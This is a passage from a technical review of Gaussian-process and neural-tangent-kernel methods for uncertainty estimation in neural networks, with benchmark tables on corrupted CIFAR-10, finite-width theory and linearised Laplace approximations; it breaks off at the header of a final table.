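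Milios, Camoriano and colleagues had already proposed a principled alternative in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (2018). They interpret the labels as outputs of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. They report essentially the same accuracy and uncertainty estimates as full Gaussian process classification, with a fraction of the computation.

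### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues had built a benchmark of 80 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. They tested seven methods with 20-layer residual networks, and deep ensembles of ten networks did best overall. Adlam and colleagues ran the regression model on the same images. The table gives the quartiles of each score over the 80 versions.

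| Method | Brier score: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Calibration error: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process, squared exponential kernel | 0.568 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Process, fully connected kernel | 0.569 | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| Process, convolutional kernel | 0.435 | 0.464 | 0.515 | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
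| Single network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Network with temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Adlam and colleagues report that under severe corruption, the convolutional process has the best Brier score and a lower calibration error than any of the networks. Its median Brier score, however, is worse than that of all seven methods in the benchmark, including the single network, because its median accuracy is only 65.9%, too low for good calibration to offset.

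The three kernels have nearly the same calibration error at the upper quartile, between 0.065 and 0.071, although the convolutional kernel is more accurate. One of the three is the squared exponential, which is not derived from a neural network. Calibration under severe corruption therefore seems to be a property of Gaussian process regression in general, perhaps because models with modest accuracy have less of it to lose.

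### An infinite-width kernel on pre-trained features

To improve accuracy, Adlam and colleagues removed the output layer of EfficientNet-B3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and used its features as inputs to a fully connected infinite-width kernel. Researchers had put Gaussian processes on learned features before, but not with the kernel of a deep infinite network. Gradient descent learned the features, and only the layers added on top are infinitely wide. The model uses regression, and the kernel on the feature vectors is quick to compute.

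They then fitted this model to CIFAR-10 with the features frozen and used the 80 corrupted test sets to compare it with finite output layers on the same features.

| Output layer | Negative log-likelihood: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Calibration error: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.913 | 1.517 | 2.662 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| Plain, temperature scaling | 0.406 | 0.612 | 0.988 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
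| Ensemble | 0.823 | 1.411 | 2.492 | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.243 |
| Ensemble, dropout and temperature scaling | 0.382 | 0.569 | 0.932 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Gaussian process | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.905 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Gaussian process, 1,000 training images | 0.562 | 0.746 | 1.075 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.104 |

The Gaussian process performs far better than the plain output layer and the ensemble of output layers. Compared with a combination of ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling, its likelihood is slightly better at the outer quartiles and slightly worse at the median. The Brier score follows the same pattern. Its clearest advantage is in calibration error under heavy corruption, 0.044 against 0.079. Both have a median accuracy of 81.3%. Temperature scaling alone closes most of the gap between the plain layer and the Gaussian process, but it requires fitting one number.

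The result with 1,000 training images is perhaps the most useful in practice. At that size, the matrix computations take well under a second, and the median likelihood and calibration are still much better than those of the plain layer trained on the whole set. The median accuracy is lower, at 75.8%.

The supplement to the paper contains three results that favour simpler methods:

- Someone who can afford to retrain all the weights of EfficientNet on CIFAR-10 does better without the process. The retrained network had a median negative log-likelihood of 0.320, and a Gaussian process on its features had 0.374.
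- On the features of a large residual network trained from scratch, the process had a median of 0.570. The network itself had 0.553, and an ensemble of five such networks had 0.483. The process was better only in calibration error, with a median of 0.017 against 0.062 and 0.066.
- Replacing the infinite-width kernel by the squared exponential on the EfficientNet features gave very similar benefits. The features and the Gaussian process matter more than the kernel's connection to neural networks.

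Adlam and colleagues also state that stronger baselines appeared while they were preparing the paper, and that they don't compare against them. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) describes that collection of baselines, which covers 19 methods on nine tasks, with tuned settings and published code. Its lists for CIFAR and ImageNet include ensembles, dropout, variational methods and several substitutes for ensembles that need less computation, but no infinite-width kernel.

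### Later tests

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about unfamiliar inputs. They computed the exact posterior standard deviation across a plane, using data drawn from two clusters. With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low near the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, it did not reflect where the data were. Finite networks of moderate width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved like their infinite limits, so the problem comes from the prior and not from an approximation.

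The simplest example is a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. A noise-free label at x therefore also determines the function at 100x, so the variance there is zero, however far 100x is from any training example. The variance is also zero at an all-zero input, such as a completely black image, before the model has seen any data. Adding biases weakens both effects.

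D'Angelo and Henning trained the process on 1,000 examples to tell two digits apart. It gave at least one picture of clothing a lower standard deviation than some of the test digits. This agrees with the result on house numbers, where the average confidence of the process fell only modestly. The corruption benchmark is an easier test, which measures whether the average confidence matches the accuracy on each set of images.

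They show that changing the nonlinearity can fix the problem in low dimensions. A network with cosine units has a kernel close to the squared exponential, so its standard deviation is low near the data and rises away from it. But they also argue that good predictions can conflict with high uncertainty away from the data. On a periodic function, a periodic kernel had about half the test error of the squared exponential (0.014 against 0.029) because it assumes that the pattern continues, but this assumption also made it confident far from the data.

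Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that finite Bayesian networks can be less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, a sampled Bayesian residual network was 44% accurate and the same network with ordinary training was 69% accurate, although the Bayesian network was more than five points better on clean images. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights on them never affect the training predictions and keep their random prior values. If noise makes those pixels bright, the random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero. The same applies to any linear combination of pixels that is always zero in the training set.

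The infinite-width process has the same Gaussian prior on its weights, so such pixels affect its predictions too. Bright corner pixels increase the kernel value K(x, x) but not the dot products with the training images. Correlations with the training set therefore fall and the variance rises. The higher variance is sensible even when accuracy suffers.

Kernels lose more accuracy than finite networks under a mild shift. In 2023, Adlam and colleagues also tested the accuracy, but not the calibration, of their best convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set with the same ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 79.4%, while the matching finite network's fell from 96.0% to 89.8%.

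All the tests so far score one prediction at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) argues that decisions depend on *joint* predictions for several inputs. It compares a coin known to be fair with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, but all flips of the second coin agree, so one flip reveals which kind it is.

On small artificial problems, they found that ensembles and dropout were no better than a single well-tuned network at single predictions, and hardly better at joint predictions for ten inputs. Samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior reduced the joint error from 1.37 to 0.95. Decision quality correlated with the quality of joint predictions but not with that of single predictions. A Gaussian process provides the covariances between test inputs that joint predictions need, but Adlam and colleagues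 treated the test points as independent, so their benchmark could not measure this benefit.

*Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that infinite-width Bayesian networks can do well at Bayesian optimisation when the search space has many dimensions, and uses one as a benchmark. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared exact Bayesian inference with gradient descent for infinitely wide networks on MNIST. With many training examples, the two agreed on the relative spread of the loss. Adlam's group had also seen similar calibration with the tangent kernel.

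Other recent tests add uncertainty estimates to a trained network without changing its predictions. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) fits a one-dimensional Gaussian process to each first-layer unit to add a variance to the network's mean prediction. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) uses the same two out-of-distribution datasets as the 2020 tests, house numbers and CIFAR-100, but its network is an ordinary convolutional one with about five million trained parameters.

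## 2020 to 2026: what the infinite limit leaves out

On the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, a Gaussian process on pre-trained features had a median accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 65.9% for the convolutional infinite-width kernel. Part of that gap comes from the extra images used in pre-training. The rest comes from learned features, which an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling cannot acquire because its kernel does not depend on the labels.

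### Why labels cannot change the kernel

In a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of N units, the output is exactly a Gaussian process once the hidden weights are given. Its kernel is

K̂(x, x′) = β + (α/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(x))φ(zⱼ(x′))

Bayes' rule gives more weight to draws of the hidden weights whose kernel makes the observed labels likely, and this reweighting is how a finite Bayesian network learns features. As N grows, K̂ becomes the same for nearly every draw, so reweighting the draws has less effect on the kernel. In the limit, the prior and the posterior both concentrate on the single kernel K.

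*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the Gaussian process limit analogous to the one that networks trained by gradient descent approach when each weight barely moves. Neal had already called the Gaussian process limit "disappointing" in the 1990s because its hidden units represent no hidden features. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) revisited this remark in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*.

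### The variance of an untrained representation

Suppose the post office describes each handwritten digit by two numbers, one for its shape and one for the colour of its ink, each either +1 or −1. Two digits with the same shape in different inks are the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows how much of the prior variance at the second digit remains after a noise-free label for the first, using the kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. In the last two rows, the kernel receives only the feature that a trained network would have kept.

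| Input to the kernel | Correlation | Prior variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and ink | 0.32 | 90% |
| Shape only, after training to read digits | 1 | 0% |
| Ink only, after training to sort by ink | 0 | 100% |

The labels determine which of the last two rows is appropriate. The infinite-width kernel leaves 90% in both tasks, so a clerk reading digits would receive many letters the machine could have handled.

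Learned features can also make the variance too small. If each digit shape in the training set always appeared in its own ink, the labels could not show whether shape or ink mattered. A network that kept only the ink would then assign no uncertainty to a new shape in a familiar ink.

### Kernels against trained networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee and colleagues trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the kernels of the same architectures. Plain training used squared error and a small learning rate, with no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table shows test accuracy for three-layer fully connected networks of width 2,048 and eight-layer convolutional networks with 512 channels, all scaled so that the tangent kernel has a limit.

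| Architecture | NNGP kernel | One network, plain training | Average of 64 networks | One network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% | 46.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional, flattening | 66.7% | 60.7% | 71.3% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 78.0% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% |

For fully connected networks, averaging the predictions of several networks closed almost the whole gap. A single network makes larger errors mainly because of randomness from its initialization. This randomness makes trained networks disagree, and the infinite-ensemble formula computes that disagreement. Subtracting each network's initial output, which removes some of the randomness, raised a single network's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7% but had little effect on the averaged networks.

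The flattened convolutional network gained most from training changes that break its correspondence with the kernel. At learning rates that would make a linear model diverge, a real network can avoid divergence by moving to a region where its tangent kernel is smaller, which changes its features. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty that corresponds to kernel regression pulls them towards their starting values. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%.

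A further test suggests that these changes let the network use its shared filters. When Lee's group shifted or cropped the test images, a wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly.

Better preprocessing helped the kernels too. *Whitening*, which removes most of the correlation between pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.5%, within two points of the best comparable single network. With data augmentation as well, the kernels reached 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8% for the three architectures, while the best trained networks reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7%.

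Fixed kernels do best when learned features add little. Fortuin reports that a support vector machine with a tangent kernel can beat the network the kernel was derived from on small datasets. Throughout the 2020 comparison, the kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks beat finite fully connected networks trained without data augmentation. That study measured accuracy but not variances, so it does not show whether the most accurate kernels also had the best error bars.

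### Does more width help?

A wider network can represent more functions, so comparing narrow and wide networks does not isolate the effect of feature learning. Pleiss and Cunningham separated the two effects with *deep Gaussian processes*, in which the outputs of one Gaussian process become the inputs of the next. With a suitable kernel, a deep Gaussian process with one unit per layer can approximate any continuous function, so extra width adds no capacity. A finite Bayesian neural network is a special case of a deep Gaussian process, with simpler kernels in its layers.

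They proved that a deep Gaussian process also collapses to an ordinary one as its hidden layers widen. A model that feeds hidden values into a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process only if the covariance of its outputs is the same for every draw of the hidden values. Suppose that both layers use a squared exponential kernel, with the second layer's squared distances divided by the number of hidden units H. The average squared difference between the hidden values at x and x′ tends to 2(1 − k₁(x, x′)), where k₁ is the first layer's kernel. The kernel of the whole model therefore tends to

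exp(k₁(x, x′) − 1)

This kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs. Pleiss and Cunningham fitted such models to noisy data with a sudden step. With one hidden unit, the posterior had long-range correlations on each side of the step and short-range ones near it, and fitted the step well. As the width grew, the correlations became the same everywhere and the fit got worse.

They then sampled the posteriors of two-layer models on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training examples. Models of every width had the same prior mean and covariance. They chose the settings that maximised the marginal likelihood of the limiting Gaussian process, which if anything favoured the limit. The likelihood of the test labels was highest at a width of one or two for deep Gaussian processes, and usually at 8 to 16 hidden units for Bayesian neural networks. At larger widths, it fell towards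 the limit's value.

Depth had the opposite effect. The next table gives the average log-likelihood of the test labels (higher is better) for models with the same prior mean and covariance but different depths.

| Dataset | Training examples | One layer (Gaussian process) | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 231 | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 |
| Boston housing | 378 | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 |
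| Energy efficiency | 576 | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 |
| Concrete strength | 772 | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 |
| Power plant | 1,000 | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 |
| PolTele | 1,000 | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 |

The deeper models have heavier-tailed priors because they mix Gaussian processes with different kernels, so labels can affect their predictive variance directly. Since the likelihood depends on the error bars as well as the means, these results suggest that the infinite limit gives somewhat worse uncertainty estimates even on small datasets. Fixed kernels outperform networks trained to a single solution on small datasets, but they don't outperform carefully sampled narrow networks. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so Pleiss and Cunningham kept the datasets small.

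They also trained ordinary networks with fixed weight decay. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers did best at widths between about 500 and 1,000. On MNIST, with strong weight decay, accuracy peaked near a width of 1,000, but with very weak weight decay it hardly fell as width increased. Lee's group tuned the weight decay and found that wider networks were usually better, except for flattened convolutional networks. So the harm from width in ordinary networks seems to depend on keeping the weight decay fixed.

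### Corrections in powers of 1/width

One approach adds a correction proportional to 1/N to the infinite limit. For the excess kurtosis of a random ReLU network, 3(1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 3, the first correction is 15L/N. With 50 units per layer, this gives 0.90 for three layers and 3.0 for ten, compared with exact values of 0.99 and 4.8. The first correction is therefore accurate only when the depth is small compared with the width.

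In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) developed a diagram method for deriving such corrections to both kernels, layer by layer. In their tests, the corrected values matched averages over up to a million untrained random networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also proved that the average of Θ(x, x) needs no correction in ReLU networks, although the values for pairs of different inputs do.

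The closed-form variance needs correcting at order 1/N, where the outputs are no longer Gaussian and the tangent kernel is random and changes during training. The corrections can be computed recursively, but several of them require a number for every combination of four inputs. For 1,000 training examples, that is 10¹² numbers before using symmetry. The corrections are therefore more useful for theory than for error bars on a real dataset.

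### Width that grows with the data

Corrections in 1/N assume that the width N is much larger than the number of training examples n, which is rarely true in practice. A second approach lets n and N grow together at a fixed ratio r = n/N. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate posterior for deep nonlinear networks in this setting by treating the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel as if the layer were linear. In a fully connected network with one output, the fluctuations then reduce to a single random factor per layer, with mean 1 and variance 2/N.

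Under the prior, the factors are very likely to be near 1, but with as many labels as units, conditioning on the labels can move them away from 1. The posterior for the product of the factors concentrates around a single value Q. The network then predicts like a Gaussian process with kernel QK, so the closed-form variance still holds approximately, with K replaced by QK.

For noise-free labels and one hidden layer, their equations reduce to a short condition on Q. Let t = yᵀK⁻¹y/n, which averages 1 if the labels really come from the prior. Then

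Q = 1 − r + rt/Q

Suppose that the labels are twice as large as the prior implies, so that t = 4.

| Training examples per hidden unit, r | Q, the factor on the variance |
|---|---|
| 0 (the infinite-width limit) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| Very large | 4 |

The value t is also the factor that maximises the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process. A finite network therefore automatically does part of what a practitioner does when fitting the signal variance. Without noise, Q changes only the variance.

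Baglioni and colleagues compared the theory with posterior samples from networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. The networks were trained on up to 500 examples from an artificial dataset or from pairs of classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference in training and test error between the finite networks and the infinite limit. In some runs the test error crossed the infinite-width prediction as depth increased, which a first correction proportional to depth cannot reproduce.

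The theory is less accurate when both depth and r are large. With r = 2.5 and six or more hidden layers, the sampled networks sometimes stayed near the predicted error for a long time, up to millions of steps with some samplers, then dropped suddenly to a lower error that the theory does not predict.

A single factor also cannot change the correlation between two inputs, because it multiplies every variance and covariance equally. The correlation between the two digits in different inks stays at 0.32, so a noise-free label for one still leaves 90% of the variance at the other.

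In convolutional networks, the factor becomes a matrix that reweights pairs of image positions, so finite width changes the posterior means as well as the variances. The same formula applies with the reweighted kernel. For 500 FashionMNIST images of pullovers and coats, the theory reproduced much of the change in individual predictions and variances. Networks with fewer channels had lower training error but higher test error, so finite width did not help here.

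### Scalings that keep feature learning

In the fixed-kernel regime, a network's output is a sum over its N hidden units divided by √N. Dividing by N instead makes each unit's contribution 100 times smaller in a network with 10,000 units, so each weight must move by about 1 instead of 1/100, and the features change substantially. Theorists call this *mean-field* scaling, and a closely related rule for deep networks is *maximal update*, or μP. Under either rule, the features change during training even at infinite width. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025), average accuracy across tasks often peaked at an intermediate strength of feature learning, so more feature learning is not always better.

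The drawback is that dividing the output by another √N divides its prior variance by N, so in the limit there is no prior spread left for the data to reduce. Bayesian versions usually reduce the noise variance by the same factor so that the prior does not outweigh the labels.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, analysed a version of this limit in which each label counts N times. The posterior kernel κ over the training inputs then minimises

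I(κ) + ½ yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y

The term I(κ) measures how unlikely κ is in a random network, and the second term measures how poorly it fits the labels. They proved that the chosen kernel differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the labels are not all zero, so the features depend on the data. But the posterior concentrates on its most probable functions as the width grows, so the limit provides no error bars. At finite width, one can study the uncertainty from the shape of the objective around its minimum, which requires numerical optimisation. Their experiments used one hidden layer.

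Other theories track how the full n-by-n kernel of every layer adapts to the labels. *Lecture notes: From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026) connects them with the theories that only rescale the kernel. Baglioni and colleagues argue that when n is comparable to the width, solving the adaptive theories' coupled equations is not fundamentally simpler than sampling the weights.

They also applied their rescaled kernel to μP networks with four hidden layers and 1,000 images of cars and planes. At width 4,000 the kernel was 0.12 times the standard infinite-limit kernel, so at low noise the variance shrank to about 12% of its standard value. Their theory predicted the test error well, even though the images were visibly separated by class in the hidden features of the sampled networks. Nearly all the improvement over standard scaling came from the smaller variance, since the mean predictions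 were about equally accurate.

The test error averages over posterior samples, so it equals the squared error of the mean plus the predictive variance. Any method that narrows the posterior without harming the mean lowers this error, so the improvement does not mean that the error bars are better. A calibration test would have to check whether the smaller variance matches the actual errors.

Two other fixes change the prior instead of the output scale. The first places narrow layers between infinitely wide ones. The narrow layers still learn features, and the limit is a deep Gaussian process. The second, from Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), makes the weights attached to each hidden unit dependent, so that some units still noticeably influence the output in the limit and represent hidden features. The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, with non-Gaussian outputs that may have heavy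 tails. Neither model has a single closed-form variance. The Gaussian process formula applies only for given hidden values in the first model or given random scales in the second, and one must then average over them.

### Correlated weights for convolutions

The loss of weight sharing in flattened convolutional networks has a simpler cure, because it comes from the prior and not from the infinite width. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, let the output weights at positions p and p′ have correlation exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance between the positions and ℓ is a length-scale. The kernel is then

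K(x, x′) ∝ Σₚ Σₚ′ exp(−d(p, p′)/ℓ) E[φ(u)φ(v)]

with u and v the filter responses at p in x and at p′ in x′. A very small ℓ gives flattening, and a very large one gives average pooling.

For the two earlier images with one bright pixel each, ten columns apart, ℓ = 10 gives a correlation of 0.41. A noise-free label for one image then leaves 83% of the prior variance at the other, compared with 100% under flattening and 0% under pooling. An intermediate ℓ thus expresses the belief that shifting an image changes its label a little.

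The limit is still a Gaussian process, and its variance still has an exact closed form. The computation takes about as much work as with pooling, because it includes every pair of positions. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk's experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 took around ten days on one GPU. An intermediate correlation in the last layer performed best, but only modestly better than pooling.

Evidence from trained networks supports the choice of prior. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examined the filters of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and found strong correlations between weights within the same filter, but none between channels. The correlations in the infinite-width kernel are still a fixed assumption, however. The labels can be used to adjust ℓ through the marginal likelihood, but the kernel cannot learn from them which shapes matter.

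## 2020 to 2026: variances from the gradients of a finite network

One way to combine learned features with a formula for the variance is to train an ordinary finite network and then apply the formula to a linear approximation of it. The kernel is the *empirical NTK*, the tangent kernel computed from the trained network's gradients.

### A linear model around the trained weights

Write ŵ for the trained weights. For weights w close to ŵ,

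f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + ∇f(x)·(w − ŵ)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at ŵ. The right-hand side is linear in w, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Suppose that the displacement of each weight from its trained value is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance τ². A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the linear model is a Gaussian process at any width. Its mean is the trained network's output, and its kernel is

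k̂(x, x′) = τ²∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Conditioning on the training labels, with noise variance s², gives the usual formula:

variance = k̂(x, x) − k̂(x, X)(K̂ + s²I)⁻¹k̂(X, x)

where K̂ is the matrix of k̂ between training inputs. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance does not depend on the labels, as in the infinite-width theory. But the network no longer has to be infinitely wide, so the theorems that equate the variance with the spread of retrained networks, or with the network's own Bayesian posterior, no longer apply. The formula is exact only for the linear model. In return, the labels can shape the kernel, because they determine ŵ.

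Each digit has a shape and an ink, both either +1 or −1, and a small network computes f = v(a·shape + b·ink). If training to read shapes has led to v = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, the gradient with respect to v, a and b is (shape, shape, ink). Two digits with shape +1 but different inks have gradients (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), so their correlation is 1/3, and a noise-free label for one leaves the other with 89% of its prior variance.

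The trained network ignores the ink, but the variance allows for a nonzero b. If the training set also contains the other shape in both inks, the data determine b and the variance at both digits falls to zero. If each shape appears only in its own ink, the 89% remains. A kernel that used only the shape, which is the feature the network learned, would leave no variance.

### The Laplace approximation gives the same variance

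The Laplace approximation, applied to the weights, leads to the same variance by a different route. The centre of the Gaussian is the trained weights, and its covariance C is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including the penalty from the prior. One part of that matrix contains second derivatives of the network itself, which are too expensive to compute, so practitioners usually drop it. For squared error this leaves

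C⁻¹ = I/τ² + (1/s²) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The dropped part is zero for a model that is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, therefore argue that dropping it amounts to replacing the network with its linear approximation, and that predictions should use the linear model too. This method is called the *linearised Laplace approximation*.

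Its variance at x is ∇f(x)ᵀC∇f(x). With a single training example whose gradient is g, and with τ² = 1, C equals I − ggᵀ/(s² + |g|²). A new input with gradient h then has variance

|h|² − (g·h)²/(s² + |g|²)

This is the Gaussian process variance for one training point. A standard matrix identity extends the result to any number of points. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) credits Khan and colleagues with observing in 2019 that the Laplace posterior is the true posterior of the linear model. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the method as a Gaussian process with the empirical NTK as its kernel.

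For a classifier, the formula is only approximate. With two classes, a training example to which the network assigns probability p acts like a numerical label with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for p = 0.5 and about 101 for p = 0.99. An example that the network classifies with near certainty therefore hardly reduces the variance at nearby inputs unless τ² is large.

### Computing it

The exact formula takes a lot of memory and computation for a large network. For example, a network might have P = 25 million parameters, roughly the size of the standard image network ResNet50, and sort n = 50,000 images into ten classes. One gradient takes up 100 megabytes in single precision, so storing the gradients of all ten outputs for every image takes 50 terabytes. Unlike in the infinite limit, different outputs have nonzero covariance, so the kernel matrix has 500,000 rows. By the earlier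 estimates, storing it takes 2 terabytes and solving the linear system takes more than two days. Inverting the P-by-P matrix C⁻¹ instead would require 2.5 petabytes to store that matrix.

Using only the gradients with respect to the last layer's weights makes the problem much smaller. These gradients are the network's final features, and ResNet50 has 2,048 of them per image. In regression, all the classes share one 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which takes up 17 megabytes.

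Other shortcuts keep all the layers. One treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's block of C⁻¹ by a product of two small matrices. Another uses a low-rank approximation of the kernel. *Sketching* shortens every gradient to a few hundred numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products.

### Sampling by training linearised copies

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, avoid the large matrices by sampling:

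1. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² to every trained weight.
2. Starting from there, train the linear model on the original data by gradient descent.
3. Repeat with new noise, and use the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty.

Gradient descent on a linear model moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples. The data determine the final weights in those directions, and the weights keep their random noise in all others. In the digit example with one label, training changes only the component of the noise along (1, 1, 1). The remaining variance at the other digit is τ²(3 − 1/3), which matches the formula with no label noise.

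The copies do not need the random function that He and colleagues added to each ensemble member, because the noise on the weights already makes the copies differ initially, with a covariance proportional to the empirical NTK. The variance is proportional to τ², so one can choose τ² on validation data without retraining.

The theorem requires linearly independent gradients and a convex loss with a finite minimum. Cross-entropy does not meet these conditions. In a 2026 follow-up study, the group trained the copies of a classifier to reproduce the original network's scores under squared error, which meets them.

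Training a linear copy takes few passes through the data because it starts close to a solution. On a protein dataset, the method took 1.4 seconds and a deep ensemble took 1,015 seconds. Their negative log-likelihoods were almost the same (0.209 and 0.203), but the method's mean prediction was more accurate.

On FashionMNIST, a small convolutional network took 158 seconds to train and the linear copies took another 89, compared with 1,587 for an ensemble. The single network's calibration error was already 0.006, and the copies hardly changed it. The ensemble's was 0.013. The copies helped mainly in telling clothes from handwritten digits. The usual measure of this is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The AUROC was 0.840 for the single network, 0.876 for the ensemble and 0.904 for the copies.

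### Is the last layer enough?

Using only the last layer treats the learned features as certain. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* argues that this misses the uncertainty from the earlier layers. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with theory and experiments in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*

The theory compares the two kernels by their *free energy*, the negative log marginal likelihood. It assumes that the networks have random weights and that the number of examples, the input dimension and the layer widths grow together in fixed ratios. The labels are independent standard Gaussians, unrelated to the inputs. With such labels, no model can have a free energy per example below ½(1 + log 2π) = 1.42, the value for a model that treats the labels as noise with variance 1.

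With suitable settings, both kernels approach this bound when the layers have many more units than there are examples. When the examples far outnumber the units, only the all-layer kernel approaches it, and the free energy of the last-layer kernel grows without limit as the assumed noise goes to zero. A kernel built from 2,048 features can fit at most 2,048 arbitrary labels exactly. Examples commonly far outnumber units in practice. ResNet50, for example, has about 625 ImageNet training images per final feature.

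This advantage disappeared when Wilson and colleagues trained the networks. On artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several regression datasets, the last-layer kernel had a lower free energy than the all-layer kernel. But this comparison uses the labels twice, because the trained network that serves as the mean has already fitted them. The term for fit is then close to zero for both kernels, so which one has the lower free energy depends mostly on which has the smaller determinant. The random-label theory cannot show which kernel suits a real task, because its labels are unrelated to the inputs.

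The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence. In regression the two kernels were equally good, but neither gave very informative error bars. The published likelihood scores appear to omit the constant ½ log 2π. If so, the fixed error bar used as a reference for the infinite-width kernels scores log r + ½, where r is the root mean squared error. The table compares this score with the published ones (lower is better).

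| Dataset | All layers: error | All layers: score | All layers: fixed-bar score | Last layer: error | Last layer: score | Last layer: fixed-bar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.330 | −0.32 | −0.61 | 0.310 | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.047 | −2.40 | −2.56 | 0.042 | −2.56 | −2.67 |
| Power plant | 0.244 | −0.89 | −0.91 | 0.243 | −0.90 | −0.91 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.042 | −1.56 | −2.67 | 0.043 | −2.20 | −2.65 |
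| Proteins | 0.623 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.630 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Song year | 0.839 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.829 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

On the study's nine datasets, the all-layer variances beat the fixed error bar once, by a small margin, and the last-layer variances never did. The infinite-width kernels had the same problem in 2020. A likely reason here is that the sampling method leaves out label noise, so its variance is zero at the training inputs even when their labels are noisy.

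For image classifiers, the study measured how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separates correct predictions from wrong ones and from predictions on unfamiliar images. Both columns in the next table are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. All the networks are ResNet50s, and each method used ten samples or networks.

| Training data | Method | Wrong predictions | Unfamiliar images | Time |
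|---|---|---|---|---|
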